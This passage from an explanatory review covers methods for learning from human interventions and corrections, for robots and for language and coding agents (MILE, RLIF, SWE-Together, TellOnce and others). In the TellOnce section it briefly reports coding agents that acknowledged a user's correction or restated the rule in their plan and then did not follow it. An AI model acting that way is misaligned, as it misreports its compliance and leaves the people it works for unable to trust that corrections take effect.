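With a real person supervising, the policy succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, against 46% for the next-best method. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 with the next-best method. In a separate test with a program as the expert, the full method reached 81%, cloning alone 42%, and the preferences alone 4%. The program used the same rule for taking over with every method, so the on-screen path can't be the only reason for the advantage. All the tests were in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows and demonstrates the best action.

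Liu and colleagues look for the fault in the two seconds before a takeover, while Cai and colleagues look for danger in the half-second after it. Which window makes more sense depends on whether the person was reacting to a mistake or anticipating one.

### A formula for stepping in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE* (Model-based Intervention Learning), try to learn from silence by modelling the decision to step in. In their model, someone watching the arm carry the mug has an action in mind and has to guess what the arm will do next, because a robot can't easily announce each movement before making it. They step in if their own action seems better than the one they expect from the arm by enough to justify the effort.

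Let Q be the value of an action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. The perceived gap is Q(own action) minus the average Q of the actions the person expects from the robot. The person steps in when this gap, plus some random error in their judgement, exceeds the cost c of intervening. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, then

P(step in) = Φ(Q(own action) − E[Q(robot's action)] − c),

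where E denotes the average and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. (The full model also averages over the different actions that the person might have in mind.)

Suppose the arm is about to make a mistake, and the person's own action would be better by 2:

| Situation | Perceived gap | Cost | Chance of stepping in | Chance of silence |
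|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, controls within reach | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Attentive, controls awkward | 2 | 3 | 16% | 84% |
| Too trusting, controls within reach | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 69% |

Silence can mean that the person approves, that stepping in is too much trouble, or that they wrongly expect the robot to do well.

The formula also shows how strong silence is as evidence. Suppose half the robot's actions are mistakes of this kind and half are as good as the person's own. In the first situation, silence raises the chance that an action was good from 50% to 84%. It raises the chance to only 54% when the controls are awkward, and to 55% when the person trusts the robot too much. A takeover is stronger evidence of a mistake when it takes more effort. The chance that the action was a mistake is 84% if the effort is 1 and 99% if it is 3, since hardly anyone would go to so much trouble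 over a good action. Even reliable silence is a limited guide. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that avoiding interventions does not determine a single best way to behave.

The robot doesn't know Q, so Korkmaz and Bıyık replace it with the person's policy π, which the robot can learn. They assume that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), much as Jeon and colleagues do, so Q(a) − Q(a′) = ln π(a) − ln π(a′). If the two Q-values differ by 2, the person would choose the better action e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the worse one.

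One neural network learns the person's policy, which becomes the robot's new policy. A second learns what the person expects the robot to do. Half the training loss measures how well the formula predicts, at every step, whether the person stepped in. The other half measures how well the policy predicts what the person did when they had control. Steps where the person stayed silent therefore affect the policy, but the robot doesn't simply copy its own actions from them. The engineer sets c, the effort of stepping in, by hand. If the controls are more awkward than the engineer assumed, the robot will treat the person's reluctance to use them as approval of its actions.

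### How well MILE predicts people

Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, Sirius, Intervention Weighted Regression and RLIF, which treats interventions as negative reward. MILE came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks, with only 15 runs to learn from. But the simulated supervisors stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage.

A test with a real arm and a real person is more convincing. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance, and its initial policy couldn't do it. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE's policy succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

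Ten people then supervised the arm on the same task. MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network trained on the same history, and better than always predicting silence. They had control for about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting silence would be right about two-thirds of the time. The participants had first watched three of the robot's runs, so they probably had a fair idea of what it would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations are accurate, and the study doesn't show how well the formula would work for someone who trusted the robot too much.

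They also acknowledge that the formula accounts for only the present moment, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm over 24 training runs, and used separately trained policies to estimate the value of every action and situation. People tended to take over after the robot had spent some time making no progress or losing ground. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were hardly any worse than its actions at other times.

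Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated people who become likely to step in when progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold. Tests with these simulated people ranked six learning methods in exactly the same order as tests with real people. Simulated people who judged one action at a time, or stepped in at random, gave a less accurate order. The comparison covered only six methods and a handful of participants. Still, if people wait for a stall, their silence beforehand doesn't mean they approve of each step, and the cause of the trouble may lie well over two seconds before they step in.

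The takeovers themselves were also worse than full demonstrations. This casts some doubt on giving takeovers five times the normal weight, though the simulated people and tasks may differ from those in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### What the timing suggests about the goal

If a robot knows when people tend to object, it can infer what they wanted from the timing of an objection. Suppose a robot arm carrying a block passes the blue hole on its way to the red one, and the person grabs the arm just as it turns towards the red hole. If the block belonged in the red hole, the person would have had little reason to step in at that moment, so the blue hole becomes more likely.

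Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this with 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who watched a robot arm put shaped blocks into holes of the right colour. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole. The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's motion and a possible goal. They then compared many possible goals and gave higher probability to those under which the person was likely to step in when they did.

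At the start of a correction, the robot can measure only where the person has gripped it and which way they are pushing. Adding the timing of the correction improved its early estimate of the goal, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the planned path. By the end of a correction, timing added nothing, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore most useful for responding before the person has finished. But most people waited to step in, and only 6.5% of corrections came in the first 70% of the arm's path.

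Like Teegavarapu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that a person's decision to step in depends on the robot's earlier motion as well as its current position. Their model, which used seven features of the motion, predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency of the path.

The effect of trust is less clear. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people intervene later as a robot improves, and they built this into their experiment by raising the supervisor's tolerance over time. But in the study that supplied Wang and colleagues' data, people stepped in earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Perhaps people expect more of a competent robot and notice its lapses sooner. A learner therefore can't assume that people who trust a robot will always stay silent.

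### Twenty people and a web agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in on a language agent. They asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each, half of them standard and half of their own choosing. The resulting 400 runs make up the CowCorpus dataset. The agent, a browser extension running GPT-4o, highlighted each click or text entry before carrying it out, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. The totals imply that people carried out 35% of all actions, but the averages per task imply less than 20%, so their share is uncertain.

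People gave three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- **Mistakes.** The agent chose the wrong item, acted too soon or got stuck in a loop. In one case it set a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- **Preferences.** The agent ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100, or the person had left something out. Some people didn't mention which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent choosing another.
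- **Difficult websites.** The agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a test for human visitors, or a page failed to load. Some people also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they had seen before, especially one that they couldn't undo.

Only the first kind clearly shows that the agent's previous steps were bad. When someone takes over to solve a CAPTCHA, the agent may have done everything right up to then, and Sirius's zero weight would discard those good steps. The toothpaste example conflicts with MILE's formula, which assumes that the person already knows how good each action is. The people in that example may not have thought about brands until the wrong one appeared, so their earlier silence may not have meant approval.

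Guo and colleagues also sorted the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back:

| Style | How often | When | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Alternated with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent usually finished alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently gave control back |

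The researchers had set the sorting procedure to produce four groups, so the number four is not a finding. But the differences between the groups matter for interpreting silence, because ten steps without an intervention are better evidence of approval from a hands-on user than from a hands-off one.

### Predicting when a web user will step in

Guo and colleagues then trained two language models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. Accuracy rose by 61.4 percentage points for one model and 63.4 for the other. These gains look large because the untrained models did much worse than a simple guess. The larger model, Gemma 27B, started at 23.9% because it predicted an intervention at almost every step. After training it reached 85.3%, the same score it would have got by always predicting no intervention.

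Judging from the scores, the test contained 37 interventions in 251 steps. Gemma raised 16 alarms, of which 8 were right, so it missed 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, caught 21 when given two examples and time to reason, but it also raised about 74 false alarms. In another test, showing a model what the person had done earlier in the run raised its accuracy from 76% to 81%, so the history of the run appears to help, as it does with robots.

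In the final study, the agent asked for help only when a trained model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people rated it on six questions about effort, control, speed and fit with their preferences. Its average rating was 36.8% higher than the original agent's, but the comparison is loose because only four of the 16 had used the original. Better timing may not explain the improvement, since the trained models missed most interventions in testing. People gave the new agent 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions, so they may have liked being asked less often.

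### Counting corrections to coding agents

If silence is at least weak evidence of approval, a better agent should need fewer corrections. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure coding agents. They selected 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and agents, including some of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected. A language model then played each original developer, with the same aims and similar reasons for objecting.

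After each of the agent's turns (here, a full response, which may include many tool calls), the simulated developer either sends a message or stays silent. Silence is the default. Another model labels the messages, and each run receives a score:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges.

In a correction, the developer says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge is only a hint that it is. One correction and two nudges together score 1.4. New requests and ordinary questions don't count, which helps separate the agent's failures from the developer's changes of mind.

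Across seven models, those that solved more tasks needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average correction score of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with a score of 2.17. The measure is less useful for separating models of similar ability. GLM-5.2 needed slightly less correction than GPT-5.5 (1.53 against 1.59) but solved fewer tasks.

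The simulated developers were believable. When four people tried to pick the real developer from pairs of sessions, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to chance. But a simulated developer considers every turn, doesn't tire and has no reason to save effort by staying quiet, so in MILE's terms it is always attentive and its cost of intervening is close to zero. With real developers, the count would be harder to interpret, because a low one could also mean that they had stopped checking.

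### When the person can see the action first

Korkmaz and Bıyık assumed that people must decide before they see what the robot will do. With language agents, people often see the proposed action first. Guo and colleagues' agent highlighted its next click, and a coding agent's approval prompt shows the proposed command. People who read the proposal don't have to guess what the agent will do, so the gap in MILE's formula becomes the value of their own action minus the value of the proposed one. They may still misjudge the consequences. A developer can read every line of the script that removes duplicate customers without thinking of relatives who share an email address.

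The formula also assumes that the person is looking. Suppose a developer reads only one proposal in four and approves the rest unread. With a gap of 2 and a cost of 1, the chance that the developer steps in falls from 84% to 21%. If half the proposals are bad, as in the earlier example, an action that meets silence has only a 55% chance of being good. Silence is about as uninformative here as it is from an attentive person with awkward controls. If a log records only approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the developer read carefully or clicked without reading. It might help to also record how long the prompt stayed open, or whether the person scrolled through the script.

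The effort of objecting probably also grows during an agent's run. Grabbing a robot's arm takes about the same effort at any point, but a developer who has ignored a coding agent for 20 turns has to read those turns before objecting sensibly. If each unread turn adds to that effort, silence becomes weaker evidence as the run goes on.

The delay before an objection is also harder to allow for with language model agents. Liu and colleagues could discard 15 steps because their operator reliably took about two seconds to react. A developer may object seconds after a command or the next morning. Suppose the developer complains after the script has deleted the relatives' records. The agent made its mistake perhaps 40 tool calls earlier, when it treated a shared email address as proof of a duplicate. Discarding the last 15 steps would remove the deletion from the training data but leave the decision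 that caused it.

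## How does a learner work out what a correction meant?

Once a learner has found the step a person objected to, it still has to work out what was wrong with that step. A push on a robot's arm can change the mug's height, its tilt, its distance from the laptop and the length of its path, and the person may have cared about only one of these. Copying the corrected path would be little help once somebody moves the laptop. If the robot can infer the reason for the push, it can apply the correction in situations the person never showed it.

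### A push as evidence about a hidden objective

Losey and colleagues treat a push as evidence about θ, the weights that the person puts on the features of the motion. The robot knows the features and starts with a guess at the weights. It revises this guess while the arm is still moving:

1. The robot works out a complete path from the push. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeps the start and end where they were, and takes the result as the path the person wanted.
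2. It adds up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ(corrected) and Φ(planned).
3. It moves the weights by the difference: θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)].
4. It plans the best path for the new weights and follows that path instead.

If the corrected path scores higher on a feature, the weight on that feature goes up.

The rule in step 3 treats people as noisily rational (usually, but not always, choosing the better option), as Jeon and colleagues do, and adds a cost for effort. The probability of a corrected path is then roughly proportional to exp(R − λd²), where R is the total reward along the path, d is its distance from the planned path and λ is the cost of effort. The robot looks for weights that make the corrected path much better than the planned one, without moving far from its earlier guess. Writing ΔΦ for the difference in features, it maximises

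θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖²/2α.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule in step 3. The constant α controls how far a single push can move the weights.

Learning weights takes more computation than keeping the bent path, but it saves the person work. In a simulation of carrying coffee past a laptop, a robot that learned weights followed the person's preferred path by itself after four corrections, while one that only bent its path after each push needed more.

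The rule is an approximation because the robot keeps only its best guess at the weights, instead of a probability for every possible set of weights. Losey and colleagues compared it with a fuller calculation in a simulation small enough to make that calculation feasible. Relative to the ideal path, the robot lost 0.62 in reward on a normalised scale with the approximation and 0.55 with the fuller calculation, so the approximation loses little extra reward in simple cases.

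### Lowering the mug without forgetting the laptop

Suppose the arm now keeps the mug clear of the laptop but carries it too high. The person pushes the arm down by 20 cm. A jointed arm is hard to push straight down, so the mug also ends up 5 cm nearer the laptop. The table shows what the robot learns if it measures both features in metres and α is 1. The starting weights are invented.

| | Height | Distance from laptop |
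|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.10 |
| Change in the feature | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| New weight, if the robot updates both | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| New weight, if the robot updates one | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The negative weight on height means the robot now prefers to carry the mug low, as the person wanted. But updating both weights has also halved the weight on staying away from the laptop. A second push like this would bring that weight to zero, and a third would make the robot prefer paths near the laptop.

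To prevent this, Losey and colleagues have the robot assume that each push concerns only one feature. It updates the weight of whichever feature changed most and leaves the other weights unchanged. The person can still correct several features during a task, one at a time.

Which feature the robot chooses depends on how the engineer scales the features. A mug half a metre from the laptop poses no risk, so an engineer might define the laptop feature to run from 0 to 1 over the nearest 20 cm. Moving the mug 5 cm within that zone would change the feature by 0.25, more than the 0.20 change in height, and the robot would update the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to be equally sensitive, which is probably harder with dozens of features than with their two or three.

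They first tested the one-feature rule with simulated people. When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, the rule made no difference. When the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it, they had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated only one.

Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held it at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, the one-feature rule brought the robot's final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the rule made the robot better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but the robot learned the right height less accurately. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored what they showed about height.

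In both tasks, the one-feature robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt less need to undo what they had taught it. They knew which rule the robot was using, which may have affected their ratings. But their corrections took no less time or force. The rule therefore seems most useful when several things are wrong at once, which is probably common outside the laboratory.

### When one push makes no sense by itself

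*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which single pushes are misleading. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the arms to move the bag to the dry side without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push towards the dry side squeezes the bag, and pushing the other arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will conclude that squeezing the bag is fine.

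If the robot waits until the person has finished and then compares the final path with the original, it learns nothing during the task. The final path can also be misleading, because the robot may avoid the obstacles in one stretch and hold the bag properly in another without doing both throughout.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes instead. For each possible set of weights, the score adds up the reward of the path after every push, counting recent pushes more heavily, and subtracts the effort of pushing. The robot compares this score with the best score possible under the same weights with the same number of pushes. If the person wants to protect the bag, a brief squeeze followed by a repair scores close to the best possible. If they don't care about the bag, some of their effort was unnecessary, so this explanation becomes less likely. Finding the best possible score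 is slow, so the robot does it in advance for a limited number of candidate weights.

Nine people each corrected the arms in five runs, and the robot had to identify their objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so treating the pushes separately was no better than guessing. The sequence matters most when people can't fix everything at once. In a simulated navigation task with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less so when there were two.

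Messages to a coding agent can depend on each other in the same way. A developer who asks the agent to delete a failing test and then write a better one still cares about tests.

### When no known feature fits

In all these methods, the robot chooses among features an engineer has given it. If the person pushes the mug away from a handwritten letter and the robot has no feature for paper, it will attribute the push to one it does have, such as height, and learn a false preference.

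*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that allows for the possibility that none of its explanations is right. The method uses β, the number in Jeon and colleagues' formula that measures how reliably a person picks the best option. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with the weights θ. If β is high, the person's pushes should fit some set of weights well. If β is 0, the model treats every push as equally likely whatever the person wants, so a push carries no information about the weights.

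Suppose the person could have pushed the robot in ten directions. If β is high, even the best-fitting weights give the chosen direction a probability of only 2%. If β is 0, every direction has a probability of 10%, so the push is at least five times as likely. The robot therefore lowers its estimate of β and hardly changes its weights. When the push fits one set of weights well, the estimate of β stays high and the robot learns from the push as usual.

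The robot can infer from a low β that something is missing, but not what. It also can't easily distinguish a push made for an unknown reason from a clumsy one. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a rich set of features can often find some combination that roughly fits a single push, and then mistake a missing feature for slight noise. It would need many more corrections to discover that no single set of weights fits them all. Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any complaint, so they may be especially prone to this mistake.

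### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

More corrections of the same kind don't help the learner work out which feature matters if the features always change together. When a harmless cup stands beside the laptop, every push away from the laptop is also a push away from the cup. The timing of the push is also unlikely to show which object prompted it.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person move the laptop. Without changing the robot's motion, the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. Because the arm's height, posture and path length stay the same, the edit must be about the object that moved. People can also use edits to express preferences that no push can convey, such as keeping two objects on the table apart.

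Ngui and colleagues trained four models on a scene with the laptop and cup side by side. When the corrections changed the robot's path, all four learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the corrections moved the laptop away instead, one model learned approximately the right preference. Its inputs were hand-chosen descriptions of the relation between the robot's gripper and each object, such as the distance between them. Two models that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area as off limits, and the fourth failed to connect the preference to the laptop. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

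A developer can make a similar edit in words. The comment "That script would be fine on the test copy" keeps the agent's action the same but changes its environment, which suggests that the problem is running the script on the live database.

### Adding words to a robot's corrections

People can also simply tell the robot the reason. *OopsieRecover*, which learned from a handful of takeovers with descriptions in words, turns them into short programs that score the robot's motion:

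cost = gate × (correction + λ·task).

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 when it doesn't. The correction term measures how far the robot is from doing what the person asked. The task term, weighted by λ, keeps the robot working towards its goal. For "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", the gate would be 1 while the robot is placing the mug, and the correction term would grow as the mug tilts.

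A vision-language model writes the program from the description and a record of how the objects moved. The system then checks the program against that record. The program must give the robot's steps just before the takeover a higher penalty than the person's steps, and one high enough to trigger the correction. If the program fails either check, the model revises it. When the robot is about to repeat the mistake, its policy, which stays unchanged, proposes several batches of actions, and the robot carries out the batch with the lowest predicted penalty.

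After eight corrections, this method successfully placed a mug in a coffee machine 84% of the time with new arrangements of the objects. A version of HG-DAgger, which trained the policy to copy the person's actions, reached only 28% with at least as many corrections. A program based on a single correction also stopped the robot from hitting the machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes. The researchers had deliberately steered the robot towards the handle, so the test shows that the program can detect the danger, but it doesn't measure how often the danger arises.

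A wrong explanation can pass both checks. If the person lifts the mug over the edge of the coffee machine, the person's steps score better than the robot's under both "stay above this edge" and "carry mugs high near any machine". *OopsieRecover* acknowledges that agreement with the recorded motion doesn't guarantee the intended meaning. Several corrections can help, because one program has to fit them all, but the person has to say which corrections are of the same type.

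*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues) describes DROC, a system that interprets corrections given only in words. A language model decides whether each correction changes the plan, as in "You should open the drawer first", or a single movement, as in "Move a little bit to the right". The model also uses context to work out what the words refer to. It needs the previous correction to interpret "a bit more", and it takes "forward" to mean towards the drawer while the robot is opening one.

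After each task or movement, the model picks out what may be useful later and stores it. For a new task, it searches its memory for similar ones, and compares images of the objects when the words aren't enough. For instance, a drawer with a knob needs a different grip from one with a horizontal handle.

DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round as Code as Policies, a system that treats every correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. Zha and colleagues then tested whether DROC could reuse corrections to its plans when given different tasks. For each type of knowledge tested, it needed an average of at most 0.67 further corrections per task, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that only looked up old plans. The tests were small, with three trials of each task. In the tests of single movements, three of the researchers gave the corrections, and they presumably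 knew which corrections the system could interpret.

The lessons DROC stores differ in how widely they apply. "Robot only has one hand" is relevant to every task. "White shelf is full" is true until someone clears the shelf, and a preference for keeping stationery in the white drawer may apply to only one user.

### "Don't use that library"

Coding agents receive most of their corrections in words, so they have less need to guess which feature a person objected to. Suppose an agent uses a library, a package of ready-made code, to match customer names, and the developer writes "Don't use that library." The developer clearly objects to the library, but the instruction could apply to this file, this project or everything the agent writes for this developer, and it may expire once the library's makers fix a bug.

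An early attempt to deal with this came from Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*. They found that language models with feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in their prompt also changed their behaviour where the feedback wasn't relevant. Their remedy, C3PO, trains the model on three kinds of request. If a user wants only code in answer to specific Python questions, with no explanation, the requests might be:

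| Kind of request | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python" | Follow the feedback |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Answer as before |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Answer as before |

For requests in scope, the model writes an ordinary answer and revises it to fit the feedback, and training makes the revised version more likely. For requests out of scope, training keeps the model close to its original answers. The near-scope requests have much the same purpose as the one-feature rule for robots, which is to prevent changes to behaviour close to what the user wanted to change.

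Models trained with C3PO followed feedback about as well as models given the feedback in their prompt, and overgeneralised it 30% less. However, GPT-4 sorted requests by whether the feedback applied to them, and the user didn't check the results. If GPT-4 treated the developer's objection to the library as applying everywhere, the model would be trained to do the same.

### Remembering a rule and following it

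*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) leaves the model unchanged and stores corrections as rules outside it. The system first decides whether a correction should last beyond the current task. If so, it records what the user asked for, where this applies, and any conditions or exceptions. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the system keeps the rule inactive and doesn't show it to the agent. The ban on the library might therefore have no effect on later work until the developer clarified it. This is cautious, since the agent may repeat a mistake but won't apply a misunderstood rule everywhere.

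TellOnce also prepares a check for each rule where it can. The check may be a short program or a question for a language model. It can block a proposed action or send finished work back for revision.

The checks turned out to matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents, and built 19 tasks from the corrections in them. The tasks contained 29 points at which one of the person's known preferences applied. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help:

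| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a memory system that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents still broke 57.5% of the preferences that applied. Giving the agents only the relevant rules worked no better than giving them the whole list. Some agents acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then didn't follow it. These preferences all came from one person, so the exact percentages may not hold for other people.

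In a larger test, simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks, and the agents then did new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke an applicable preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 73.6% with the next-best system. When the model had all of TellOnce's rules as plain text, the rate was 54.6%. Selecting the relevant rules reduced it to 49.8%, and checking and revising the work reduced it further to 34.7%.

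These results suggest that getting an agent to follow a rule is a bigger problem than deciding where the rule applies. But they may understate how much scope matters. The measure counts applicable preferences that the agent broke, so it would mostly miss cases where the agent followed a rule that didn't apply. The simulated users also had written profiles stating the conditions and exceptions for each preference, whereas a real developer may not have thought about these before complaining.

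TellOnce can also store advice about how to do the work well. With rules learned from 60 SWE-Together coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38.2 on its first attempts at 49 new ones, compared with 36.4 without the rules. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 37.0 to 38.6. These gains are much smaller than those for preferences, perhaps because a lesson from one bug less often applies to the next.

### Training on the complaint itself

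Suppose a user asks a model to answer "YES or NO" and it answers yes, but adds an explanation. The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use replies like this to train the model directly. They show the same model the reply in advance, and calculate how likely it would then have been to write each token of its original answer. The training signal for each token is

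log π(token | conversation, reply) − log π(token | conversation),

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier tokens of the answer. The signal is negative when the reply makes a token less likely, as it should for the unwanted explanation. Training then makes such tokens less likely even without the reply. Nobody has to label the mistake or write a better answer.

The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark, mostly by small amounts. For example, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on a test of general helpfulness, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding questions.

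This method helps the model find the words the user objected to, but it doesn't determine how widely the objection applies, such as whether the user also wants a one-word answer to the next question. If a company trains one model on everybody's replies, one user's dislike of explanations could also affect people who want them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the method with simulated individual users, and the model adapted to each one's preferences. Adapting to users separately would avoid mixing their preferences, but it still wouldn't show when each preference applies.

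A complaint is also only as useful as the model's interpretation of it. The same model interprets the complaint and learns from it, so if it misunderstands the complaint, training will reinforce the misunderstanding.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, measured how much a good explanation adds to a corrected action. Four student models attempted customer-service and online-shopping tasks. An expert model marked each wrong step, explained the mistake and supplied the right action. The students then trained on different parts of this feedback. These are their average success rates across the eight combinations of student and task:

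| What the student learned to produce | Average success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 42.8% |
| The right action, with the mistake removed from the history | 51.2% |
| The right action, with the mistake left in | 52.5% |
| The explanation only | 57.4% |
| The explanation, then the right action | 59.5% |

Students that trained only on explanations did better in all eight combinations than students that trained only on right actions, even though they never learned the right actions for the steps they had got wrong. With the mistake left in the history, the average difference was 5.0 points, or about 3 points without one unusually large gain. An explanation can state the rule that the student broke, which may also apply to many other actions.

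The explanations were good partly because the expert had information that the students lacked, such as reference answers and the criteria for success. When the expert didn't have this information, average success for the three smaller students fell by 7.5 points. Detailed instructions on what to look for made less difference. The expert was a model, but a human supervisor often has a similar advantage because they know what they wanted when they set the task.

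### What a stated reason settles

If explanations help a learner this much, the developer could explain what is wrong with the library. The reason would often indicate the scope as well:

| Reason | Likely scope |
|---|---|
| "It misreads the dates in this file" | This file |
| "The rest of the project uses another one" | This project |
| "Our lawyers haven't approved its licence" | All the company's projects, until they do |
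| "It has a security flaw" | Everywhere, until someone fixes it |
| "I find it hard to read" | Code that this developer has to maintain |

Words therefore remove much of the ambiguity about which feature a correction concerns, and most of what remains is about scope. This gives the agent an easier job than a robot that has felt only a push, since a person can state the scope in a few words and the agent can ask if it is unsure. But a busy developer may leave out the reason, and even a clear reason takes some knowledge to apply. For example, the agent has to know which projects belong to the company and whether the lawyers have decided.

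The reason given for a correction can also be incomplete. Suppose the developer stops the script that removes duplicate customers and writes, "Don't run this on the live database, there's no backup." The agent makes a backup and runs the script, which still deletes the records of relatives who share an email address. The developer would have objected to that too, but mentioned only the missing backup. The agent has treated one reason as the whole objection, much as the one-feature robot attributes a whole push to the feature that changed most.

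## Can people usefully correct an agent that is better than they are?

So far, the person correcting the agent has mostly known better than the agent, but that may change. A developer may supervise an agent that writes better code than they do, and a robot may handle objects more skillfully than its operator can by remote control. Whether such a person's corrections are still useful depends largely on how the learner uses them.

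### Why copying sets a ceiling

The loss in behaviour cloning is lowest when the policy gives every action the same probability as the person does, and it does not depend on whether the task succeeded. With unlimited data and perfect training, the policy would copy the person exactly, including their mistakes. Under HG-DAgger, which lets the person choose when to take over, the policy still learns to copy the same person, but in more situations.

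The operator's skill isn't a strict limit on a policy that learns from their corrections. Suppose an operator turns an object the right way in seven out of ten similar moments. A policy that always picks the operator's most common action would be right every time in those moments. But this removes only inconsistent mistakes. If the operator makes the same mistake each time, more data will reinforce it. Among language agents, Lyu and colleagues' small student model overtook its teacher only after it was also trained with reinforcement learning.

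### Learning from the objection

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, but it would do better to avoid getting so close.

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) therefore takes its reward from the timing of interventions, so nobody has to define a reward for the task itself. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that the person rarely interrupts. If drifting towards the laptop usually leads to an interruption three steps later, the robot learns to expect a penalty when it starts to drift. If the person takes over for a few steps, the learner keeps those steps as data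 without assuming that they are good.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated correctors of different skill. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position, and in another, a two-legged robot had to walk. Pen scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and walking scores are relative to a reference expert's score, set at 100. The same scales measure the correctors' skill.

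| Task and corrector's skill | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | Cloning, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker, about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker, about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |

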